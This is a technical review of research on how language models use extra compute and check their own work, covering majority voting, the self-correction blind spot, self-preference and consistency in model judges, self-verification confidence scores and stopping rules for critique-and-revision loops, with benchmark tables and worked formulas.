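For both model sizes, one answer with reasoning was at least five points more accurate than a vote over eight answers without it, and used about 40% fewer tokens. So on problems like these, a developer should turn on reasoning before adding voting. Voting over eight answers with reasoning added 1.6 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger, but used eight times as many tokens as a single answer with reasoning.

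Extra votes help more on harder problems that the model can still solve some of the time. On AIME, voting over eight samples added an average of 9.2 points for the four reasoning models. Extra votes help less when the model usually gives a wrong answer. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model got more than half of its samples wrong on 34% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 3% of the MATH-500 problems.

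Developers can save compute by stopping the sampling early. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* simulated a rule that stops once the answers reach a consensus. The rule used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50 without increasing the error rate, which was 60% because the data included many questions that the GPT-4.1 models usually got wrong.

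## Experiments on how well a model judges its own work

Voting over a model's outputs can only return the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, detecting the error takes a separate check, and using the model itself as the checker requires the fewest extra resources. The knowledge needed to detect the mistake may be missing from the model, or present but unused. A better prompt might bring out unused knowledge, but missing knowledge has to come from another source.

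### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, first version July 2025, since revised) distinguishes between these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the error is in the user's message, as if the user had proposed a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, Tsui writes the error into the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The question and the error are the same in both conditions, and only the position of the marker that shows whose turn it is changes.

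One model was asked what 1 + 1 is. When its own reply already contained "The answer is 3", it ended its turn without adding anything. When the user's message contained that sentence instead, the model objected and answered 2.

A model that corrects the user's error must have the knowledge to do so. If it leaves the same error alone in its own reply, it isn't using that knowledge. Let $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{own}}$ be the shares of examples on which the model reaches the right final answer in the two conditions. Tsui defines the blind spot as

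$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

and sets it to zero if the model never corrects the user. A value of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference. A value of 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply.

The benchmark has three datasets:

- SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round, such as "C" for the letter after A.
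- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school-level maths problems. GPT-4.1 planted one mistake in each worked solution, and Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed that the mistake leads to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder maths problems with solutions in which language models had made real errors.

Tsui ran 14 open non-reasoning models on all three at temperature zero. The average blind spot rate was 64.5%. The table shows the average share of correct final answers, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error.

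| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. On SCLI5, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each recovered from 0.4%.

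The experiment requires writing part of the model's reply, which most closed models don't allow. Tsui reports average blind spots for two that do, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the SCLI5 questions correctly when the error was in the user's message but only 42.7% when the error was in its own reply, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. The effect also appears outside arithmetic, with four open models averaging a 62.8% blind spot on puzzles about logical deduction and shuffled objects.

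However, the two conditions differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects. A user's message calls for a response, whereas a model can naturally stop after a reply that already contains an answer. Nobody asks the model to check anything in either condition, so the blind spot measures how often it fails to volunteer a correction. The same model might still reject the error if someone asked whether the answer was correct.

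### Errors that the model made itself

The 64.5% comes from errors that the tested models did not make. Tsui also collected wrong answers that three small models had given to maths problems and factual questions, and showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The blind-spot formula is not informative here, because the models had left all of these errors uncorrected in their own replies, so $A_{\text{own}}$ is zero by construction.

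The results differ so much because a planted error can fall on a problem the model finds easy, while its own errors fall on problems it has just got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B recovered from 89.5% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC when they came from the user, but from only 6.4% of its own errors on ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions. Some ProcessBench problems are much harder, but they explain little of the gap. Without the two sources of olympiad-level problems, the model still recovered from only 12.5% of its own errors.

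Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. For the remaining errors, the model may not know enough to fix them, or it may fail to use what it knows even when the error is in the user's message. The scoring adds some uncertainty in both directions because it counts only correct final answers. A model that spots the mistake but can't solve the problem counts as a failure, and one that happens to solve the problem on a second attempt counts as a success.

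For these small models, about a tenth or less of mistakes are demonstrably fixable, so the 64.5% should not be read as the share of its mistakes that a model could fix with the right prompt. Gemma's trivia results suggest something similar, since verifying and answering again cut its errors by about 15% overall.

### What "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" after the planted error helped models use this knowledge without any training, cutting the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. On GSM8K-SC, "Wait" raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, while "But" and "However" raised it to about 60%.

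The word also suggests that there is an error, and every example in Tsui's benchmark contains one, so the results can't show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. If a model is right on 90% of questions and the word lets it fix a tenth of its errors, its accuracy rises by one percentage point. That gain disappears if the word also makes the model abandon just over 1% of its right answers. A developer would need to measure both effects before adding "Wait" to every reply.

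### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui's explanation is that most models' training data rarely shows a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. In five common datasets that teach models to follow instructions, the median example contains none of the words that often mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 of these words, respectively. Reasoning is much longer than an ordinary reply, which would raise the counts anyway, so the comparison is only suggestive.

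Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included mistakes and corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about maths, yet the model improved on the maths datasets, so it seems to have learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more maths.

The 76.0% slightly overstates the improvement, because after fine-tuning the model became worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three datasets, which lowers $A_{\text{user}}$ and so shrinks the blind spot. On GSM8K-SC, for instance, $A_{\text{user}}$ fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. But $A_{\text{own}}$ rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so most of the improvement was real.

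Reasoning models fit the same explanation. Tsui found that their blind spots were small and sometimes negative, meaning that a model did better when the error was in its own reply. On such errors, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% across the datasets with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the average to 79.3%. The blind spot in this form is probably a smaller problem for models that reason before they answer.

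Tsui also looked inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each of $N$ examples, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error in both conditions and averaged the differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\text{own}}^{(i)} - h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model processes an error in its own reply makes its activations more like those for a user's error. Subtracting three times $d$ raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. The same $d$ also helped Llama on the other two datasets, so its effect isn't specific to one kind of problem.

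This shows that the model's internal representation of whose turn it is causes only part of the blind spot, since 25.8% is still far below the 65.2% that Llama reached when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" hardly moves the activations along $d$, so it must work in some other way. Tsui thinks the model may have learned early in training to associate such words with reconsidering.

### A mathematical explanation with serious gaps

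Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a more general cause. In their theory, an error in the model's own text grows as the model continues writing, until the model can no longer detect it. They describe the model's state after step $t$ as a list of numbers $h_t$ and assume that each step adds something to the previous state:

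$$h_t = h_{t-1} + f(h_{t-1}, x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The matrix of derivatives $J_t$ converts a small change in $h_{t-1}$ into the resulting change in $h_t$. Multiplying these matrices over $T$ steps gives $F_T$, which converts a small change at the start into its effect at the end. The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $F_T$, and it determines whether changes grow or shrink when $F_T$ is applied repeatedly. For example, if the state is a single number and each step multiplies a change by 1.1, the change is about 2.6 times as large after ten steps, while at 0.9 per step about a third of it remains. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when $\rho \ge 1$.

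Their equation doesn't describe how these models work. It requires a single state that passes from token to token and accumulates changes. Nearly all language models are transformers, which instead do this kind of addition from layer to layer while processing one token. The next token starts from its own representation in the bottom layer and gets information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention.

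The theory also doesn't easily explain why the error's position matters. Petrova and Vejsiu treat a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance in its state. But in Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed text that the model did not choose, and the same network processes them. A growing disturbance also doesn't imply that the model will miss the error, because an error that leaves a larger trace could just as well be easier to notice.

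The account of "Wait" contradicts the rest of the theory. Petrova and Vejsiu let $\kappa$ stand for the relative size of the change that a correction word makes to the state, and claim that the word works if and only if

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The paper predicts a blind spot only when $\rho$ is 1 or more, but in that range the threshold for $\kappa$ is zero or negative. Any word that changes the state would then work, and the paper itself calls the threshold "vacuous" there. To reproduce Tsui's 89.3%, it uses $\rho = 0.95$, where its own theory predicts no blind spot to reduce. The proof is also inconsistent, because it derives the condition that $\kappa$ must be below the threshold and then concludes that it must be above.

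Petrova and Vejsiu report large blind spots in two ordinary models with $\rho$ above 1 and small ones in two reasoning models with $\rho$ below 1. The two pairs also differ in training, so the training-data explanation predicts the same result. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The main comparison starts from a blind spot of 64.5%, exactly Tsui's average for 14 models, but the four text models Petrova and Vejsiu tested average about 36% in their own results. Training data remains the better-supported explanation because the blind spot shrank when Tsui changed the data.

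### Do models favour their own text?

Self-preference means that a model, acting as a judge, scores text it wrote higher than the text deserves. This concerns text the model really did write, unlike Tsui's planted errors, which only appeared to be the model's own. Mancoridis and Hitzig's *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* cites two 2024 studies, by Panickssery and colleagues and by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that model judges systematically favour their own outputs or certain styles of writing.

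A strong model may score its own answers higher because they are better, which wouldn't be a bias. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with medical images by looking only at wrong answers, and each model was still more likely to accept its own. The models could have done this without recognising their own writing. A model gives a wrong answer because it finds that answer plausible, and it is likely to find it plausible again when it judges.

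Tsui suggests that systems of several agents could reduce the blind spot, because one agent's output reaches the next as a message from outside. Moving the check to another agent should therefore help with errors that a model would correct in a user's message, but it won't do much for errors that the model would miss there too.

### Agreement between generating and judging

If a model uses one understanding of a concept when it writes and another when it judges, its verdicts are hard to interpret. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested for this by asking a model to produce something with a stated property and then asking it whether the result had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then answered the rewritten question. Choosing any other option counted as an inconsistency.

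The 12 tests fall into three groups, covering altered questions, explanations that are sound or deliberately flawed, and examples or properties of a concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 3,951 trials with 491 concepts on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so they adjusted the scores for chance with the same formula Althoubi used for guessing. A model that agrees with itself on 80% of yes-or-no trials scores 0.6, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

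Agreement averaged 0.89 across the models when a model judged its own example of a concept, but only 0.60 when it judged a list of such examples. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on the "none of the above" test, which is within the margin of error of chance. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example, listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked, and then judged that the example did not have all of them.

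An inconsistency shows that something went wrong but not where. If a model accidentally leaves a correct option in a question it rewrites, choosing that option is good judgement but counts as a failure. A model that tends to approve whatever it sees can also look consistent without a stable grasp of the concept, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the two.

They describe a dilemma for developers. A consistent model is desirable because its review is more likely to apply the standard it used when writing, but it may also approve its own mistakes. The evidence comes from their medical data, where a rise of 0.1 in the consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake that clinicians had identified. The association is significant when the analysis accounts for repeated measurements of the same models ($p = 0.036$), but it rests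 on differences between only ten models.

The association becomes much weaker without one of the 12 tests, which checks whether a model will write an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. Leaving out any of the others changes the association little. Mancoridis and Hitzig connect this test to a common medical failure, in which a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a safety warning or the signs that a patient should go to hospital. This suggests that the danger comes less from consistency itself than from models approving incomplete work. They recommend using low-cost tests like these to find models whose work needs outside review, rather than choosing the most consistent model.

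### Self-verification as a confidence score

A model's judgement can be useful even if it often accepts wrong answers, as long as it scores them lower than right ones. A system could then answer when the score is high and decline when it is low. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, from May 2026, Phalod tested whether the probability a model gives to "True" when judging its answer works better than scores that don't require a second call to the model.

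Phalod used multiple-choice questions, and the models didn't write out their answers. A program instead calculated how probable the model found the text of each option. For an option with $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, the two scores are

$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(t_j), \qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{L}$$

where each probability depends on the question and the option's earlier tokens. The program selects the option with the highest score and converts all the scores into shares that add up to one. The winner's share is the confidence, called LL-SUM or LL-AVG depending on the score.

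LL-SUM and LL-AVG can select different options. Suppose one option has two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another has four tokens with probability 0.6 each. Their log-probabilities sum to about $-1.39$ and $-2.04$, so LL-SUM selects the shorter option with 66% confidence. The average log-probabilities are about $-0.69$ and $-0.51$, so LL-AVG selects the longer one with 55% confidence. Averaging removes the penalty for length but brings the options' confidences closer together.

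Phalod tested five models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions about popular misconceptions. The table shows the AUROC of each confidence score with the standard verification prompt.

| Model | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: self-verification | ARC: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: self-verification | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM |
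|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification has a much smaller advantage over LL-SUM than over LL-AVG. For Qwen-7B, its AUROC is 0.886, compared with 0.555 for LL-AVG, which is barely better than chance. LL-SUM reaches 0.753 without a second call, so self-verification's lead over it is about 60% smaller. On TruthfulQA, self-verification is worse than LL-SUM for all five models. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 means that it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

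Models may notice a slip in their reasoning more easily than a false belief, which would explain the difference between benchmarks. Phalod suggests this but notes that the benchmarks differ in other ways too. This explanation would fit the medical results, in which models mostly repeated the same error when they solved a question again.

The benefit of self-verification also depends on how many wrong answers a developer can accept. If no more than 10% of the answers given can be wrong, self-verification lets Qwen-7B answer 46% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, compared with 33% for LL-SUM and under 1% for LL-AVG. If 20% can be wrong, self-verification and LL-SUM let it answer almost the same share, 67% and 68%. On TruthfulQA with the same 20% limit, LL-SUM lets it answer 35% of the questions and self-verification less than 1%.

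These comparisons aren't entirely fair to self-verification. In Phalod's experiment, the model judged the answers that LL-AVG selected, while LL-SUM scored its own selections, so some of LL-SUM's advantage may come from selecting better answers rather than from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A fairer test would also have the model verify the answers that LL-SUM selects.

The verification prompt mattered for some models. When Phalod reworded it as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620, which moved it from below LL-AVG to slightly above. Qwen-7B's scores hardly changed. Within the Qwen family, the larger model was the better judge on both benchmarks, but size isn't enough by itself, since the similarly large DeepSeek-R1-Distill did worse than LL-AVG on both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was trained on the output of a reasoning model, but the test took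 its verdict from the next token, leaving it no room to reason. Its poor result may reflect that format more than its ability to check an answer.

Even where self-verification ranks answers well, a score of 0.9 may not mean that 90% of such answers are right. Phalod found cases in which self-verification improved the ranking but its scores matched the actual error rates less closely than LL-AVG did. A developer who wants to use these scores has to choose the cut-off on questions with known answers, and use the same questions to check whether the second call improves on LL-SUM.

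## What happens when critique and revision are repeated

A confidence score only helps a system decide whether to show an answer, while a self-critique loop also rewrites it. Rewriting can fix errors, but it can also make correct answers wrong.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

The best-known version of the loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model does every job, with a different prompt for each:

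1. The model writes a first answer.
2. The model reads the question and its latest answer, and writes feedback. The prompt includes examples of feedback that points to a particular fault and proposes a change.
3. A program decides whether to stop, either because the loop has reached a set number of rounds or because the feedback contains a signal that the answer is good enough.
4. If the loop continues, the model writes a new answer with all its earlier answers and feedback in view, and returns to step 2.

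For example, the model writes a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to $N$ one at a time. In its feedback, the model says the program is slow and suggests the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which it uses in the next version.

Madaan and colleagues ran up to four rounds of critique and revision with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and scores rose by about 20 points on average. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. When the models had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

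Maths was the exception, with no model gaining more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths problems, so it rarely gave the model anything to fix. Gains exceeded five points when an outside source told the model its answer was wrong.

*Reflexion* (2023) used outside signals from the start. After each attempt, the model turns a score or a pass-or-fail result from its environment into a short note, which it reads before trying again. The reported gains were 22 points on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, 20% on HotpotQA and up to 11% on a Python programming benchmark.

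### What the correct labels did

Some of these gains depended on information that a deployed system wouldn't have. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, point out that Reflexion and another early method compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. Under that rule accuracy can't fall, because the loop never revises a right answer. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the correct labels:

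| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two rounds, with labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The labels can produce a large gain even without any critique. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose a program uses the labels to find GPT-3.5's wrong answers, then randomly picks two of the other four options for each question and checks them against the label. This would fix half the errors on average and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that the loop achieved.

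Without labels, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Its accuracy probably fell so sharply on CommonSenseQA because many of the wrong options sound relevant, and a request to review the answer makes the model more likely to switch to another option. The wording of that request mattered a lot. One round of revision lowered Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58.0% with another. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions per benchmark, so its smaller losses amount to a handful of questions.

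Huang and colleagues also questioned Self-Refine's gains on the task with 30 concepts. They argue that the feedback prompt gave the model clearer instructions than the original prompt. When they put those instructions in the original prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and the loop lowered the score to 75.1. In a separate test on GSM8K, several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while voting reached 88.2%.

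### What newer models do

Results with newer models are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 29 open models one chance to revise their answers on up to three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in just under half of the 82 model-benchmark pairs: 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal inference).

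Revision can make many correct answers wrong even where accuracy rises most. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but revision made 19.1% of its initially correct answers wrong. The starting score is very low for this model, so some of the gain may come from repairing unfinished or badly formatted answers.

Zhang separates the two effects with a recovery rate $c$, the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and a harm rate $h$, the share of right answers that it spoils. If accuracy starts at $a$, one revision changes it by

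$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,h$$

Revision can lower a strong model's accuracy even if it rarely spoils a right answer, because the model starts with many more right answers than wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, got 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right at first. Revision fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers (a recovery rate of 27%) but spoiled 31 of its right ones (a harm rate of 2.5%), so accuracy fell slightly. About half of the model's first attempts hit a limit on reasoning length, so these rates may not hold when it has room to finish.

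On harder tasks, even strong models from 2025 gained little from repeated revision. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item. Over five attempts without feedback, GPT-5's pass rate went from 27.5% to 29.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.5% to 31.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 8.1% to 7.9%.

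These models could improve their answers when they knew what to fix. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini the whole checklist without marking which items it had failed, its pass rate reached 75.8%. When they told Claude Opus 4.1 exactly which items it had missed, its pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. This feedback came from the same checklist that graded the answers, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what ordinary comments would achieve. Results without feedback were generally poor, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points on law problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 could correct itself on the AIME mathematics competition.

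Reasoning models may benefit less from added self-correction because they have already done some checking. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports only marginal gains for such models. But in *First Try Matters* (2025), over 90% of the reflections these models wrote in their reasoning after reaching a first candidate answer only confirmed it.

Further rounds usually add less than the first. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy levels off after one or two rounds. Open-ended answers improved quickly, but then more right answers turned wrong. Multiple-choice answers hardly changed, even when they were wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their own answers up to five times, and the revisions added almost no information about the correct answer after the first pass.

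*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports more favourable results with small Qwen models. Later rounds of refinement continued to fix wrong answers and spoiled relatively few right ones. Having Qwen2.5-1.5B write a critique before each revision raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.6% to 58.0%, a gain of 12 problems. Repeated revision can therefore help when it fixes more answers than it spoils.

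### When another round helps

A simple model shows how the verifier's errors and the reviser's errors combine. Suppose that in each round the verifier judges the current answer, and the generator revises it only if the verifier rejects it. Let

- $v$ be the probability that the current answer is right,
- $A$ be the false acceptance rate and $B$ the false rejection rate,
- $r$ be the probability that revising a wrong answer makes it right,
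- $d$ be the probability that revising a right answer makes it wrong.

A right answer becomes wrong only if the verifier rejects it and the revision then spoils it, which has probability $Bd$. A wrong answer becomes right only if the verifier catches it and the revision works, which has probability $(1-A)r$. After one round, the probability of a right answer is therefore

$$v' = v(1 - Bd) + (1-v)(1-A)r$$

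The change is $v' - v = (1-v)(1-A)r - vBd$. This is Zhang's formula, with the recovery and harm rates broken down into what the verifier and the reviser each contribute. The gain and the loss balance at

$$v^* = \frac{(1-A)r}{(1-A)r + Bd}$$

On average, another round helps when $v$ is below $v^*$ and hurts when it is above. If the rates stay constant, $v$ moves towards $v^*$ from either side. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a similar limit from the overall rates of keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) also separates revision into two rates, and mentions independent work by Liu and Meng that uses them to model repeated rounds.

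Take $A = 0.4$, $B = 0.2$, $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$. The loop fixes $0.6 \times 0.3 = 18\%$ of wrong answers per round and spoils $0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$ of right ones, so

$$v^* = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.10} \approx 0.64$$

Each round closes 28% of the remaining gap to this value:

| Starting accuracy | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.6% | 72.4% | 70.2% | 67.3% | 64.3% |
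| 50% | 54.0% | 56.9% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 64.3% |

The same loop makes one model worse and another better, even though it fixes a larger share of wrong answers than it spoils of right ones. False rejections can also matter more than false acceptances. If the verifier caught every wrong answer but still rejected 20% of right ones, $v^*$ would be 75%. If it still accepted 40% of wrong answers but rejected only 10% of right ones, $v^*$ would be 78%.

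These numbers are only an illustration. Real rates differ between questions and change as the loop runs, because the easy errors are fixed first. The model also assumes that the verifier makes a new judgement every round and can reject an answer it accepted earlier. Many loops stop at the first acceptance, which changes the long-run result.

### VRR-Stop

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, use a similar model to decide when a loop should end. In theirs, every round revises the answer, whatever the verdict. With $\alpha$ for the probability that a revision fixes a wrong answer and $\beta$ for the probability that it spoils a right one, the balance point is

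$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

This is the formula above with a verifier that rejects everything ($A = 0$, $B = 1$). With $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$, it gives 38% instead of 64%. The verifier in the example helps despite missing 40% of errors, because it sends wrong answers for revision three times as often as right ones.

VRR-Stop, the system that Wu and colleagues built, uses the verifier to decide whether to start another round. The verifier votes on each answer eight times, and the system combines the votes with the verifier's estimated error rates to get the probability $b$ that the answer is right. It then estimates the gain from one more revision,

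$$G = (1-b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta$$

and continues only if $G$ is positive. It estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from up to 300 labelled pairs of answers before and after revision.

The tests included maths, programming and tool use. In the ordinary maths setting, Qwen2.5-3B fixed 42% of its wrong answers and spoiled 2% of its right ones in the first round. The balance point, the accuracy at which fixed and spoiled answers cancel out, was therefore 95%. In the main stress test, Wu and colleagues gave the model a corrupted copy of the problem when it revised, while the verifier saw the original. The model then fixed 32% of wrong answers and spoiled 79% of right ones, and the balance point fell to 29%.

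In one problem, the task was to find the total cost of a service that charged every 10 minutes. The first answer, 75 dollars, was right but got only four of eight votes. In the corrupted copy, the 10 minutes had become 17, so the revised answer was 40 dollars. It got six votes and the system accepted it.

The table shows the share of correct final answers on GSM8K. VRR-Guard is a fallback that replaces the current answer only if a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes.

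| Setting | No revision | Five rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted revisions | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, corrupted revisions | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The paper's main result, in the second row, is that VRR-Stop beat five fixed rounds of revision by 60.6 points when the experiment had sabotaged the loop. Its 2.2-point lead over no revision could be due to chance. Without the sabotage, five fixed rounds did best. The experiment shows that a stopping rule can prevent large losses when revisions are harmful, but it doesn't show that ordinary loops are this harmful.

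VRR-Stop failed with Llama-3-8B. The verifier accepted 36% of wrong answers and 39% of right ones, which means its votes carried almost no information about whether an answer was right. VRR-Stop greatly underestimated how often the verifier rejected right answers, so it kept revising them.

Wu and colleagues warn that acceptance can rise while the answers get worse. This clearly happens to individual answers, as in the 75-dollar problem. In the Qwen stress test, revision spoiled a right answer at some point on 55% of the problems, and a majority of the votes approved 24% of those damaging revisions. For the average over many answers, the warning needs a qualification. The share of answers that the verifier accepts is

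$$A + (1 - A - B)\,v$$

If the error rates are constant and the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, this share must fall when $v$ falls. Wu and colleagues say that a weak verifier or changing error rates could make the two move in opposite directions, but by this formula a weak verifier could do this only if its error rates also changed. The rates could change if the revised answers become more persuasive without becoming more correct.

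The reviser's rates change from round to round. In the ordinary setting, the share of wrong answers that Qwen fixed fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth. Estimates from the first round can therefore greatly overstate how useful later rounds are.

### Rules for stopping

No common stopping rule guarantees both that the loop will end and that the answer will be better than the first one.

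| Stop when | Does the rule guarantee an end? | Does it guarantee a better answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The loop reaches a fixed number of rounds | Yes | No |
| The verifier approves | No, it may never approve | No, it may approve a wrong answer |
| The meaning stops changing | No, the text may keep changing | No, a stable answer can be wrong |
| The estimated gain from another round is zero or less | No, the estimate may stay positive | No, but it improves the odds if the estimates are accurate |
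| The answer passes an outside test | No, no answer may pass | Only for what the test covers, and only if an answer passes |

In practice, developers add a maximum number of rounds to the other rules.

Stopping when the verifier accepts an answer protects right answers better than running a fixed number of rounds. In the worked example, if the loop stops at the first acceptance and each verdict is independent, an answer that starts right has a 92% chance of ending right, and one that starts wrong has a 29% chance. A model that starts at 80% accuracy ends at 79%, instead of falling towards 64%, because most right answers leave the loop before a revision can make them wrong. A model that starts at 50% reaches 60%.

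In that example, fewer than 1% of answers would still be in the loop after ten rounds. Real verifiers can approve answers much less often. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested a loop in which one call to a small Llama model wrote an answer and another criticised it. Under a rule that stopped the loop when the critic approved, all 60 test questions ran to the six-round limit. Verifiers can also accept wrong answers. In Zhang's test on GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B kept all 1,301 answers that a program could read, and 768 of them were wrong. It gave no clear verdict on 432 of the answers, and the system treated the missing verdicts as approval.

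**Change in meaning** takes less computation to measure. Shrivastava's program converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stops revising when the distance between successive drafts stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the rule stopped revision at the fourth round, when the answer had grown from 16 words to 162. Across the test questions, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But the first draft used 86% fewer tokens than six rounds and scored 0.700, compared with 0.670 after six rounds, though the difference in scores could be due to chance. These were short factual questions, which give revision little to improve.

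Picking the best-scoring draft for each question with hindsight raised the average to 0.785. Some of that gain must be noise, since the highest of several imprecise scores is usually too high. None of the practical rules Shrivastava tested could find the best draft. In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava claimed to have proved that the drafts must converge, but later withdrew the claim. Now only the limit on rounds guarantees that the process ends.

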